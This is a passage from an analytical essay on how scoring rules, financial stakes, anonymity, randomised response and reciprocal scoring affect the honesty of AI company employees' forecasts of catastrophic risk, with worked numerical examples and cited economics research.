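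However, the surveyor has to know the stake precisely. If the estimate of the slope is off by d dollars, a bias of d/(2b) remains, so at a payment scale of $1,000 an error of more than $20 in the $6,250 produces a bias of more than one point. An employee who has sold all their shares and receives the same extra payment will report 100%. The company would need to know every respondent's shareholding and how the market reacts to the survey, and it still couldn't accurately put a dollar value on loyalty or on the wish for a slowdown.

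Boutilier works out how much damage the surveyor's ignorance of the stake can do when the stake depends on a decision. Suppose the surveyor knows the value of each decision to the expert to within a range of width δ, and estimates each value by the same point in its range, such as the midpoint. The expert then gains at most δ by misreporting. Under squared loss on a yes-or-no question, this keeps the report within √(δ/b) of the belief. With δ at $10 and b at $1,000, that is ten percentage points. The temptation to misreport is greatest near the threshold where the decision changes, but the decision maker is almost indifferent between the options there, so a small misreport does little harm.

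An expert may also refuse to take part if they expect to do better when the decision maker has no forecast. To prevent this, the decision maker may have to pay the expert as much as they lose by not getting their favourite decision. Boutilier concludes that the scheme suits experts whose interests are close to the decision maker's or small by comparison, and experts who can't refuse. An employer can require employees to forecast, but it would have to justify to its shareholders paying them extra for alarming answers.

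Large payments also give forecasters a stake in the outcome. Suppose the question is whether a company will have a serious data leak next year and the payment scale is $312,500. An employee who reported 90% earns $250,000 more if the leak happens. One who reported 3% loses about $294,000 if it happens and comes to light, which is a strong reason to cover it up. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that an in-house prediction market on whether a product will launch successfully may encourage sabotage. They describe every proper scoring rule that avoids giving forecasters a reason to cause harm. In the worst case, the cost of this protection relative to an ordinary scheme grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. Their rules deal with forecasters who can change the outcome, so they complement Boutilier's, which deal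 with forecasters who care about the decision.

### Cash instead of shares

A company could also remove the financial stake by paying the people who assess risk in cash, as proposed in the LessWrong forum post *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*. According to the post, nearly all AI company staff, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in shares. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so anyone whose job is to warn of danger could lose a great deal of money by doing it.

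One commenter estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares, and that replacing the shares with cash for a thousand of them would cost $600 million a year. Another replied that only a small fraction of staff work on risk evaluation. At the same pay, doing this for 16 evaluators would cost a little under $10 million a year in cash, and the company would keep the shares it would otherwise have given them.

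The strongest objection in the comments is that a warning from someone with shares is more convincing because it costs them money. The share example partly supports this. At a payment scale of $1,000, a purely selfish respondent never reports more than zero, so anyone who reports 10% must be willing to lose $625 by doing so. The commenter also thought that colleagues would listen more to evaluators they see as ordinary employees. Another commenter replied that a company should act on the estimate itself, and that if its response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, its risk management is already broken.

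Even the commenter who raised the objection favoured paying evaluators in cash, and the formula supports this. A warning that costs the forecaster money is persuasive, but only if someone gives it, and the same cost makes most people's forecasts too low. Shares would be a better signal if the surveyor knew each person's holding and could correct for it, but a surveyor who could do that would not need the signal.

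Employees who are paid in cash from now on still own their existing shares unless the company buys them back. They still depend on the company for their jobs and care about colleagues whose shares would lose value. Cash pay also doesn't remove motives to report a higher number, such as wanting the company to slow down.

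## Surveys that pay nothing for accuracy, and anonymous surveys

Staff surveys at AI companies seem to pay nothing for accuracy, so the payment scale b is zero. In the outside-stake formula, the bias V′(r)/(2b) grows without limit as b approaches zero. With no payment, even a tiny stake pushes a selfish respondent's report to one end of the scale if the surveyor takes reports at face value, which a sensible surveyor wouldn't do. Economists call reports that are free to make and earn nothing for accuracy "cheap talk", and have worked out how much a sceptical listener can still learn from them.

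### What a sceptical surveyor can learn

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A person with private information sends a message to a listener, who knows the sender's motives and then takes an action that affects them both. The paper proves that the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

Suppose a regulator asks an employee what share of the company's research AI does without human help. The employee knows the share, X, and the regulator thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The employee expects the regulator to overreact, so they want the regulator's estimate to be 0.1 below the truth. The regulator wants to minimize expected squared error, so by the earlier proof, their best estimate is the posterior mean of X given the employee's message.

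The regulator can't believe an exact number. If they did, an employee who knew that X was 0.6 but wanted the regulator to believe 0.5 would say 0.5. A regulator who expected this would add 0.1 to the report, so the employee would say 0.4, and so on. Paying for accuracy stops this because larger misreports reduce the payment by more, but these surveys don't pay for accuracy.

Two vague messages, "low" and "high", do work. Say the employee sends "low" when X is below a cutoff t. The regulator then estimates t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". An employee at the cutoff must be indifferent between the messages, so the value they want, t − 0.1, must lie midway between the two estimates:

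t − 0.1 = 1/4 + t/2

This gives t = 0.7, so the regulator estimates X as 0.35 after hearing "below 0.7" and as 0.85 after hearing "above 0.7". An employee who knows that X is 0.65 wants an estimate of 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so they truthfully say "below 0.7". The regulator's mean squared error is 0.083 without any message and 0.031 with these two messages.

A third message is impossible with a bias of 0.1. Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that successive intervals must differ in length by four times the bias. Three intervals would therefore have lengths L, L − 0.4 and L − 0.8. For these to add up to 1, the last would have to be negative.

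| How far below the truth staff want the estimate | Most messages the surveyor can believe | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

The survey conveys no information if the bias is at least a quarter of the range of answers the surveyor thinks plausible. For example, if the surveyor expects employees' beliefs about a catastrophe to lie anywhere between 0 and 10%, a wish to lower the estimate by 2.5 percentage points is enough to make the answers uninformative.

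The table shows the best case. There is always another stable outcome, called babbling, in which the surveyor ignores the answers, so respondents have no reason to make them informative.

Printing a different cutoff on the form doesn't help. Suppose the boxes are labeled "below 50%" and "above 50%" and the regulator first reads them as 0.25 and 0.75. Employees who want the regulator's estimate to be 0.1 below X will tick the lower box whenever X is below 0.6. If the regulator learns this and reads the boxes as 0.3 and 0.8, employees will tick the lower box whenever X is below 0.65. As the regulator keeps adjusting, the cutoff rises to 0.675 and eventually settles at 0.7, whatever cutoff is printed.

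The surveyor might do better by promising not to correct the answers. Employees would then write a number 0.1 below the truth, and the mean squared error would be about 0.01 instead of 0.031. This is a version of a result by Wouter Dessein, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes. In this example, a decision maker does better by handing the decision to the biased expert whenever cheap talk could convey any information. But the surveyor must keep the promise while knowing that every number is 0.1 too low.

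### Staff who always want a lower number

The employee in the example wants an estimate near the truth, but someone who owns shares may want the lowest estimate possible. A shareholder with that aim sends whichever message produces the lowest estimate, whatever they know, so the surveyor learns nothing. The shareholder is probably a better model than the employee in the example for staff whose main stake is financial.

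A surveyor can still learn something from shareholders by asking them to compare risks. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants a buyer to take either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Suppose the value of an employee's shares depends only on the sum of the surveyor's estimates for two separate risks, and the surveyor thinks each risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the employee says which risk is larger, the surveyor's estimates change from 1/2 each to 2/3 and 1/3. The sum is still 1, so the employee loses nothing, and the mean squared error for each risk falls from 0.083 to 0.056.

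But the employee is only indifferent, so any small preference could change the answer. Someone who works on one of the two products may want the other to look worse. A token payment for the correct ranking would give an employee with no such preference a reason to answer honestly, so Savage's symbolic payments might work for rankings even though they fail badly for the estimates.

### People who dislike lying

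Cheap-talk models assume that people lie whenever it helps them. Kartik adds a penalty for lying that grows with the square of the misreport, as in squared-loss scoring. He cites experiments in which people were averse to lying, and others in which they revealed more than cheap-talk models predict.

Suppose an employee minds misreporting by a given amount as much as they mind the regulator's estimate being that far from the value they want. By Kartik's formulas, adapted to staff who want a lower estimate, an employee who knows that X is 0.5 writes 0.4. The regulator expects this and adds 0.1. Employees who know that X is below about 0.14 all write zero, and they are the only ones the regulator can't tell apart. The mean squared error is about 0.0002. If the employee minds lying only a quarter as much, everyone who knows that X is below about 0.38 writes zero, and the error is 0.0045, still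 about a seventh of the cheap-talk figure.

So a moderate dislike of lying preserves most of the information in the middle of the range but very little at the bottom, where most beliefs about catastrophe probably fall. The dislike also has to be moderate relative to the employee's stake. An employee who would pay a few hundred dollars to avoid lying may still lie to protect a large shareholding.

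Some readers may also take the number literally. Kartik shows that this possibility has much the same effect as a penalty for lying. For example, an employee who wants such a reader to believe 0.4 has a reason not to write zero.

These calculations assume the surveyor knows which way staff want to push the estimate, and by how much. The critics who call insiders' warnings marketing disagree about the direction with Jacob Coxon, who says senior staff tone their fears down. If the regulator in the two-message example thinks staff want the estimate 0.1 too low when they actually want it 0.1 too high, employees switch from "low" to "high" at 0.5. The correct estimates would then be 0.25 and 0.75, but the regulator still uses 0.35 and 0.85, which are both 0.1 too high.

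### When the surveyor publishes an average

Employees who want the published figure to be accurate would report their true beliefs if surveyed alone, but averaging gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 15 of 16 employees write 4%, and the last believes 10% and wants the published average to match. That employee has to write 100%. If they instead thought the average should be 2%, they would write zero.

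Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, study a policymaker who polls people with different information and ideologies. Everyone answering truthfully can be a stable outcome in a small poll but not in a large one. A large poll can have a stable outcome in which centrists answer truthfully and extremists don't, and a pollster who ignores this gets a biased estimate and the wrong margin of error. *What's in a Poll?* (2008) finds that respondents to pre-election polls in a large electorate also have a reason to misreport, to influence how others vote. Adding respondents doesn't solve the problem, since according to *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025), a listener can't fully learn the truth even from arbitrarily many senders.

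Publishing the median removes this particular temptation, because the employee who believes 10% affects the median the same way whether they write 10% or 100%.

### What anonymity removes

An anonymous survey removes the stakes that depend on who gave an answer. The employee in the earlier example, who hides a warning to protect their reputation for good judgement, no longer has a reason to do so, because the manager can't hold a false alarm against anyone. Anonymity also protects staff from follow-up conversations and dismissal.

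Staff have some grounds for these worries. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%). "AI workers" is a loose category and a private agency ran the poll, so these percentages are a rough guide at best.

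Individual cases are better documented but harder to interpret. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, which later backed down (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors, the company accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to give an outsider frank answers under their own names.

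Many insiders who do speak choose anonymity. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has collected cases of people at AI companies who raised concerns publicly or through journalists. It lists six who gave their names and 16 who didn't.

### What anonymity leaves

Anonymity doesn't change how the published average affects share prices or policy, so shareholders who care only about money should still report zero. Some people may also mind lying less when nobody can find out.

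Anonymity also limits what the surveyor can learn. A surveyor who gets a few high answers would want to know whether they came from the people who ran the safety tests, but in a group of 16, asking about people's roles could identify them. Anonymity doesn't always hide people's views, either. If all 16 employees say the risk is above 10%, their manager knows that each of them thinks so.

### Randomised response

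In *Randomized Response* (1965), the economist Stanley Warner proposed a method that protects respondents' privacy even from the surveyor. Each person gets a spinner that points to group A with a known probability q and to group B otherwise. They spin it out of sight and say only whether it points to their own group.

Let group A be the employees who think the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. If s is the share of staff in group A, the expected share of "yes" answers is

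y = s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

Solving for s gives Warner's estimate:

s = (y + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

With q = 0.75 and 60 "yes" answers from 160 employees, y is 0.375 and the estimate of s is 25%. A single answer doesn't prove whether an employee belongs to group A. A manager who thought there was a 10% chance that a particular employee belonged to group A would raise that estimate to only 25% after seeing the employee's "yes".

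The price is a larger variance. With n respondents, the variance of the estimate is

s(1 − s)/n + q(1 − q) / ((2q − 1)² × n)

The first term is the ordinary sampling variance, and the second comes from the spinner. If s is 50% and q is 0.75, Warner calculates that the surveyor needs about 400 people to get the precision that 100 honest direct answers would give. The sample must grow by a larger factor when a view is rare. If only 5% of staff are in group A, the surveyor needs about 17 times as many people as with honest direct answers.

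With 16 respondents, the spinner alone adds an error with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. If none of the 16 thought the risk was above 10%, there would be a 40% chance of fewer than four "yes" answers, which would make the estimate negative. With 1,600 respondents, the spinner's error is about two percentage points. The method therefore suits a survey across several companies much better than a small internal one.

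Warner's calculation also assumes that everyone follows the instructions. A shareholder can say "no" wherever the spinner points, and the correction for the spinner increases the effect on the estimate. With q = 0.75, each answer counts double, so changing one answer out of 16 from "yes" to "no" lowers the estimate by 12.5 points, compared with 6.25 in a direct survey. Randomised response helps people who would tell the truth if they felt safe, but it doesn't remove a shareholder's incentive to influence the published result.

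### Paying people without knowing their names

Paying for accuracy makes anonymity harder to provide, because somebody has to connect each forecast with the person who gets the money. Under the $1,000 scheme, anyone in the payroll office could also work out the forecast from the payment. If there is no catastrophe, a respondent who said 4% receives $998.40 and one who said 25% receives $937.50. Hossain and Okui's lottery reveals less, because if there is no catastrophe, even someone who said 25% wins the full prize about 94% of the time.

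An outside custodian could give each employee a random code and keep the record of whose code is whose. Employees submit forecasts under their codes, so the surveyor sees codes and forecasts but no names. When the question resolves, the surveyor sends the custodian the score for each code, and the custodian pays the employees out of a lump sum, so the company learns only the total.

This would restore the incentive from squared loss while keeping managers out, but publishing the average would still bias employees who own shares.

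The arrangement depends on staff trusting the custodian until the question resolves. A benchmark question may resolve in months, but for a question about catastrophe by the end of 2028, the custodian must protect the list of names for years, possibly against a court order. The company must also authorise employees to share forecasts with an outsider. Sayidali and colleagues describe employees' complaints in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and the dismissals at OpenAI suggest that informal permission would not be enough.

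A partial alternative is to have a machine add a random number, zero on average, to each employee's forecast, so that the surveyor sees and scores only the result. The noise raises the expected squared loss by its variance, whatever the employee reports, so a risk-neutral employee still does best by reporting μ. At a payment scale of $1,000, noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would cost each employee $40 on average, and the surveyor could add that $40 to the fixed sum. That much noise would make it hard to tell whether any one person had forecast 4% or 25%, but it would add only about 1.6 points of error to the average of 160 forecasts.

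### The AIWI survey

AIWI developed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The core part takes five minutes and the extended part takes ten. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for. AIWI stores any contact details separately from the answers, which is one of the things a custodian would do.

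The questions cover what concerns employees know of, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for raising them. None of these topics calls for a probability, so there is nothing to score. The survey could still help someone who wants forecasts, because it may show how much fear of managers distorts what staff are willing to say.

AIWI promises not to compare or rank companies, and tells respondents that making their employer look better or worse will therefore neither help nor hurt it. Anonymity doesn't remove a respondent's financial interest in their employer, but if no published figure refers to a particular company, their shares give them little reason to distort their answers. However, a respondent who wants a whistleblower law still has a reason to exaggerate the obstacles to whistleblowing, because AIWI campaigns for stronger employee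 protections and plans to publish a report.

Anonymity also makes it hard to keep impostors out. AIWI plans to control where people enter the survey, ask trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and remove answers that contradict each other in ways that suggest bad faith. It also says it monitors metadata on how people complete and navigate the survey, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page. This inconsistency might well put off a cautious employee. Employers may object too. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over an earlier campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

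No results from the survey seem to be public as of December 2026. People who answer it may be unusually worried, unusually trusting of AIWI, or both, and AIWI will have little way to check this because the answers are anonymous.

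## Forecasts that change the outcome, and risks that cannot be scored in time

A company surveys its staff about the risk of catastrophe so that it can act if the answers are alarming. If it acts, the forecasts change the risk they describe. The proof that squared loss elicits the posterior mean assumes that the mean, μ, does not depend on the report. It also assumes that somebody will observe X and pay the respondent accordingly, which nobody would do after a large enough catastrophe.

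### A forecast that triggers a pause

Suppose a respondent believes that the risk from a model is 20% if the company releases it as planned and 2% if the company pauses to add safeguards. The company will pause if the respondent's report, r, is 10% or more. The respondent's expected loss is 0.16 + (r − 0.2)² for reports below 10% and 0.0196 + (r − 0.02)² for reports of 10% or more.

| Report | What the company does | Risk afterwards | Expected loss |
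|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Carries on | 20% | 0.192 |
| 9.9% | Carries on | 20% | 0.170 |
| 10% | Pauses | 2% | 0.026 |
| 20% | Pauses | 2% | 0.052 |

The best report is exactly 10%, the lowest number that triggers the pause, although the risk is never 10%. No report matches the risk that follows from it. A report of 20% triggers the pause, which lowers the risk to 2%, while a report of 2% lets the company continue with a risk of 20%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example about Covid-19. Any forecast above 50% of a large outbreak leads to social distancing that prevents it, and any lower forecast leads to no distancing and a large outbreak, so every forecast is wrong.

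In this case the misreport does little harm, since a company facing a 20% risk probably should pause. But the same incentive produces false alarms. A colleague believes the risk is 5% if the company carries on and 1% if it pauses. If they truthfully report 5%, the company carries on and their expected loss is 0.0475. If they report 10% instead, the company pauses and their expected loss is 0.018. At a payment scale of $1,000, the false alarm earns them an expected $29.50 more than the truthful report. Anyone who thinks a pause would cut the risk to 1% has this incentive if they put the risk of carrying on between about 1.8% and 10%.

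Removing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the company adds safeguards in proportion to the reported risk r, so that the actual risk is 20% minus half of r. A report of 13.3% would then be accurate. But the expected loss is 0.2 − 0.9r + 2r², which is smallest at r = 22.5%, and that report lowers the actual risk to 8.75%. Squared loss can therefore reward exaggerated warnings when the company responds to them.

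Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast, the best-scoring report is almost never accurate, whichever strictly proper score the surveyor uses. For squared loss on a yes-or-no event, the error is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. The example's error of 13.75 points equals this limit, which is half of 27.5 points.

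A forecast can also bring about the event it predicts. In one example, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money. If the newspaper forecast 10%, 60% or 90%, the resulting probability of a run would match the forecast. Expected squared loss, however, is lowest for a forecast of 100%. That forecast makes a run about 95% likely, and a nearly certain run is easier to predict than one with a 10% chance.

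For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct scores that keep the best report close to a true one, as long as the surveyor knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But such a score has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. They call it unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. The method wouldn't work for the pause, since moving the report from 9.9% to 10% changes the risk by 18 points.

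### One forecast for each decision

The usual fix is to ask for conditional forecasts. The surveyor asks for the risk if the company pauses and the risk if it carries on, and the respondent answers, say, 2% and 20%. Neither number becomes false when the company acts on it. Boeken and colleagues compare this to how climate scientists forecast temperatures separately for several air pollution scenarios.

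The repair works only if the forecast affects X solely through the decision. If a frightening survey also makes engineers more careful while the company carries on, the 20% will be too high.

Conditional forecasts also depend on why the company makes its decision. Suppose the company will pause only if a safety test finds something alarming, which the respondent thinks is 10% likely. If the test finds something alarming, the risk would be 40% without a pause and 15% with one. If it doesn't, the risk would be 5% without a pause and 2% with one. The correct conditional forecasts are then 15% if the company pauses and 5% if it carries on. A careless reader would conclude that pausing triples the risk, although it lowers the risk in both situations. The surveyor can reduce this problem by having the company decide straight after the forecasts come in, before it learns anything else.

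### Why a scored respondent prefers the predictable option

The surveyor can observe the outcome of only one decision, so it scores the forecast for that decision and voids the other. An honest respondent who puts the risk at 20% if the company carries on and 2% if it pauses has expected losses of 0.16 and 0.0196 respectively. With a payment scale of $1,000, they expect to be paid about $140 more if the company pauses.

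The conditional question makes a false alarm more tempting than before for the colleague who believes the risk is 5% if the company carries on and 1% if it pauses. If they answer honestly, the company carries on and their expected penalty is $47.50. If they write 10% for carrying on, the company pauses and their expected penalty is $9.90. The false 10% adds nothing to their penalty because the company never carries on, so nobody scores that forecast.

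The respondent prefers the option that is easier to predict, which need not be the safer one. In an example by Othman and Sandholm that Boeken and colleagues adapt to squared loss, a decision maker wants the more likely to succeed of two options, whose chances are 50% and 25%. An honest expert has an expected loss of 0.25. An expert who claims that the better option has only a 20% chance gets the decision maker to choose the worse one, and has an expected loss of about 0.19. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, give an extreme case in which an expert paid by the squared score would rather recommend an action that is certain to fail than the best action, because the best action's outcome is uncertain.

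A prediction market has a related problem. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, and it pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast for the option the company chooses. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If they say so, the company picks wind, and they earn nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If they also claim that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which they know is less likely to make a profit, and they earn 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

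### Removing the preference

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision maker who wants strictly truthful forecasts for every option must leave each option some chance of being chosen. With two options, the company could promise to choose the one the forecasts favour 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The surveyor then divides the loss by the probability of the chosen option, so a loss on the 5% option is multiplied by 20. The respondent's expected loss is the sum of the expected losses for the two options, whichever one the company favours, so the respondent cannot reduce it by steering the company's choice.

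This would be hard to defend for catastrophic risks. In the first example, the company would ignore a 20% risk one time in 20, which raises the overall risk from 2% to 2.9%. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) doubts that people can commit to taking sufficiently bad options at random.

Hudson's alternative is to score two or more forecasters against each other, with each one's score being their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Suppose two employees both believe the risk is 5% if the company carries on and 1% if it pauses. If both report this, each expects a score of zero whichever option the company chooses, so their scores give neither a reason to prefer one. The company must also use the more favourable (lower-risk) forecast for each option. One employee who writes 10% for carrying on then can't cause a pause, because the company uses the other's 5%. A prize for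 the best score would give people a reason to gamble, but here a small improvement in accuracy always earns a small reward.

Hudson's proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same probabilities. Staff with different evidence would still have a reason to use their forecasts to influence the company's decision. For example, an employee who is the only one to have seen a test of the current safeguards expects to outscore a colleague if the company keeps them, and so would like it to keep them.

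Another approach is to give the expert a stake in the surveyor's success. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the surveyor always follows the expert's recommendation, a payment that never encourages a bad recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the outcome's expected value to the surveyor. Every such payment amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the surveyor's project.

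For example, suppose the surveyor values the future at 1 if the company carries on without a catastrophe, 0.95 if it pauses and there is no catastrophe, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. The colleague who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if the company carries on and 1% if it pauses expects a value of 0.95 from carrying on and 0.9405 from pausing. If the colleague receives $1,000 per unit of value, they expect to earn $9.50 more by recommending that the company carry on than by raising a false alarm. To find out their probability, the surveyor can sell them the stake in 1,000 pieces, each paying $1 per unit of value, at prices that rise steadily from almost nothing to $1. The colleague will buy about 950 pieces, because they expect each to pay $0.95, and this reveals the 5%. Ordinary shares in an AI company would have the same effect only if the company's value fell by as much as the harm,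 but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders.

The surveyor can also score forecasts of something the decision doesn't affect. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast a signal that the decision maker will see anyway. An AI company could ask staff to forecast the result of a safety test that it will run before deciding about the pause. Squared loss then elicits the respondent's probability for the test result, but the surveyor still has to judge what that result implies about catastrophe.

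### Nobody left to collect

A respondent cannot collect a payment after a catastrophe that kills them or destroys the company. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay after the quarter ends. The employee is paid only if the firm survives, so they do best by reporting zero.

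In the formula, the part of the expected loss that comes from the catastrophe disappears. A respondent who believes the probability is p now faces an expected penalty of

(1 − p) × r²

This is smallest at r = 0 whatever p is. Someone who is 99% sure of a catastrophe still minimizes their expected loss by reporting zero, because the score matters to them only if it doesn't happen. Raising the payment scale doesn't help, since it multiplies the whole expression.

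After some catastrophes, the respondent might still be paid. If money is worth only a fraction s as much to them after the catastrophe as without it, the earlier formula for risk aversion applies, and they do best by reporting s times the odds they believe.

| Value of money after the catastrophe | Report if belief is 4% | Report if belief is 25% | Report if belief is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as without it | 4% | 25% | 50% |
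| Half | 2.0% | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| A tenth | 0.4% | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A surveyor who knew s could divide the reported odds by s to recover the odds the respondent believes, unless s is zero. But respondents probably disagree about what money would be worth after a catastrophe, and those most pessimistic about its value would give the lowest reports.

One way round this is to pay first and collect later. The surveyor pays the respondent b × (2r − r²) when they make the forecast, and the respondent repays 2br at the deadline if there has been no catastrophe. Their expected gain is

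b × (2r − r²) − (1 − p) × 2br = bp² − b × (r − p)²

which is largest at r = p. At a payment scale of $1,000, someone who reports 4% receives $78.40 now and owes $80 later. It is like a loan that appeals most to people who doubt they will have to repay it.

This arrangement also appeals to people who are short of cash. Suppose a dollar repaid in two years feels like 90 cents today. Someone who believes the risk is 4% then does best to report 1 − 0.9 × 0.96, or 13.6%. The surveyor can add interest to the repayment, but if it underestimates the respondent's impatience by 2% over the two years, someone who believes 4% will do best to report 5.9%. The surveyor must also collect the debt from people who may have left the company.

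### Long delays

Delay alone doesn't change the best report. If the respondent values all future money at a fraction d of its face value, the penalty is multiplied by d and is still smallest at μ. The same is true if there is only some chance that anyone will check the forecast. Lehmann points out that a surveyor could elicit honest beliefs about whether ten scientific studies will replicate by promising to repeat just one of them.

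Delay weakens the incentive. For someone who values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, a $1,000 payment scale is worth $810 on a question that resolves in two years and $80 on one that resolves in 24. If they believe 4% and report zero on the 24-year question, their expected loss is about 13 cents today. The bias from an outside stake grows by the same factor that the payment's value shrinks, so a stake that pulls a report down by one point when payment is immediate pulls it down by more than 12 points when payment is 24 years away.

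The timing of the payment can also distort the report. The surveyor may know that a data leak has happened long before it can rule one out. If it pays as soon as it knows, the "yes" payment arrives after a year on average and the "no" payment after two, so the respondent discounts the "yes" payment less and reports 4.4% instead of 4%. The surveyor can avoid this by making all payments on the same date.

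### Scoring against another panel

If nobody can observe X in time, the surveyor can score forecasts against other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, the surveyor divides forecasters into two separate panels and scores each panel on how well it predicts the other's median. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes this for risks that would take decades to resolve, because forecasters can learn within days how well they did.

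Squared loss still elicits a mean, but it is now the mean of the respondent's beliefs about M, the other panel's median. This can be far from the mean of their beliefs about X. If M will be 1%, an employee who believes the probability is 10% does best by reporting 1%. Reporting 10% would cost them $8.10 at a payment scale of $1,000. Respondents therefore lose nothing for a mistake that everyone at the company shares, and anyone who notices the mistake loses money by reporting what they believe.

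Private evidence is the main reason to ask staff for forecasts, and reciprocal scoring can suppress it completely. The employees in the earlier example have a 10% prior, and each watches a different safety test. One who learns of an incident believes 25%, and one who learns of none believes about 5%. An employee who has learned of an incident thinks there is a 30% chance that a colleague has too. If the colleague reports their true belief, the best prediction of that report is about 11% for an employee who learned of an incident and just under 10% for one who did not. Most of the difference between the two employees' beliefs is already missing from their predictions.

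The colleague is making the same calculation, however. Say that everyone writes H after an incident and L otherwise. For someone who has learned of an incident, the best prediction of the colleague's answer is 0.3H + 0.7L. Nobody gains by changing their answer only if

H = 0.3H + 0.7L

which means H = L. In a stable outcome, therefore, the two employees write the same number whatever they have seen, and any number will do.

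An outside stake makes this worse. In the earlier share example, a payment scale of $312,500 kept each employee's report only one point below their belief. Under reciprocal scoring, the same stake makes employees on each panel want to report one point below the other panel, so the only stable outcome is for both panels to report zero.

Karger and colleagues recognise that the method has undesirable stable outcomes, including collusion and lazy guessing. They want ground rules that make these impractical, so that forecasters do best by studying the question and predicting what thoughtful forecasters would say. They recommend randomly assigning highly accurate forecasters to the panels. It would be much harder to stop colleagues at the same company from coordinating.

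### Tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and others had already tested the method in 2021, in a randomised trial that Lehmann describes. They recruited 1,284 people online to make ten forecasts each. The first group received no reward for accuracy, the second was rewarded by a proper score against the real outcomes, and the third was rewarded for predicting the answers of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The third group was significantly more accurate than the unrewarded one. It was slightly less accurate than the properly scored group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two rewarded groups did not differ in the time they spent or the number of sources they consulted.

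The result is encouraging, but it is little evidence about two panels of ordinary employees predicting each other. The superforecasters were scored against the truth with a proper scoring rule, so they had no reason to guess what anyone else would say. Lehmann adds that participants may have thought the superforecasters' forecasts were more accurate than their own, in which case predicting the superforecasters was nearly the same task as predicting the outcome. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody can check whether they were right.

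The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030 in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI specialists and 0.24% among the five of them who ranked in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring. The median was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among those in the top fifth.

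The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts equally well. Hadshar suggests that this may be because superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another. If so, a surveyor who gave more weight to high scorers would be rewarding familiarity with the group, which need not make someone a better forecaster in general.

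### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, asks respondents for their evidence instead of a probability. The surveyor uses that evidence to forecast a colleague's answer, then scores the forecast against the answer the colleague gives.

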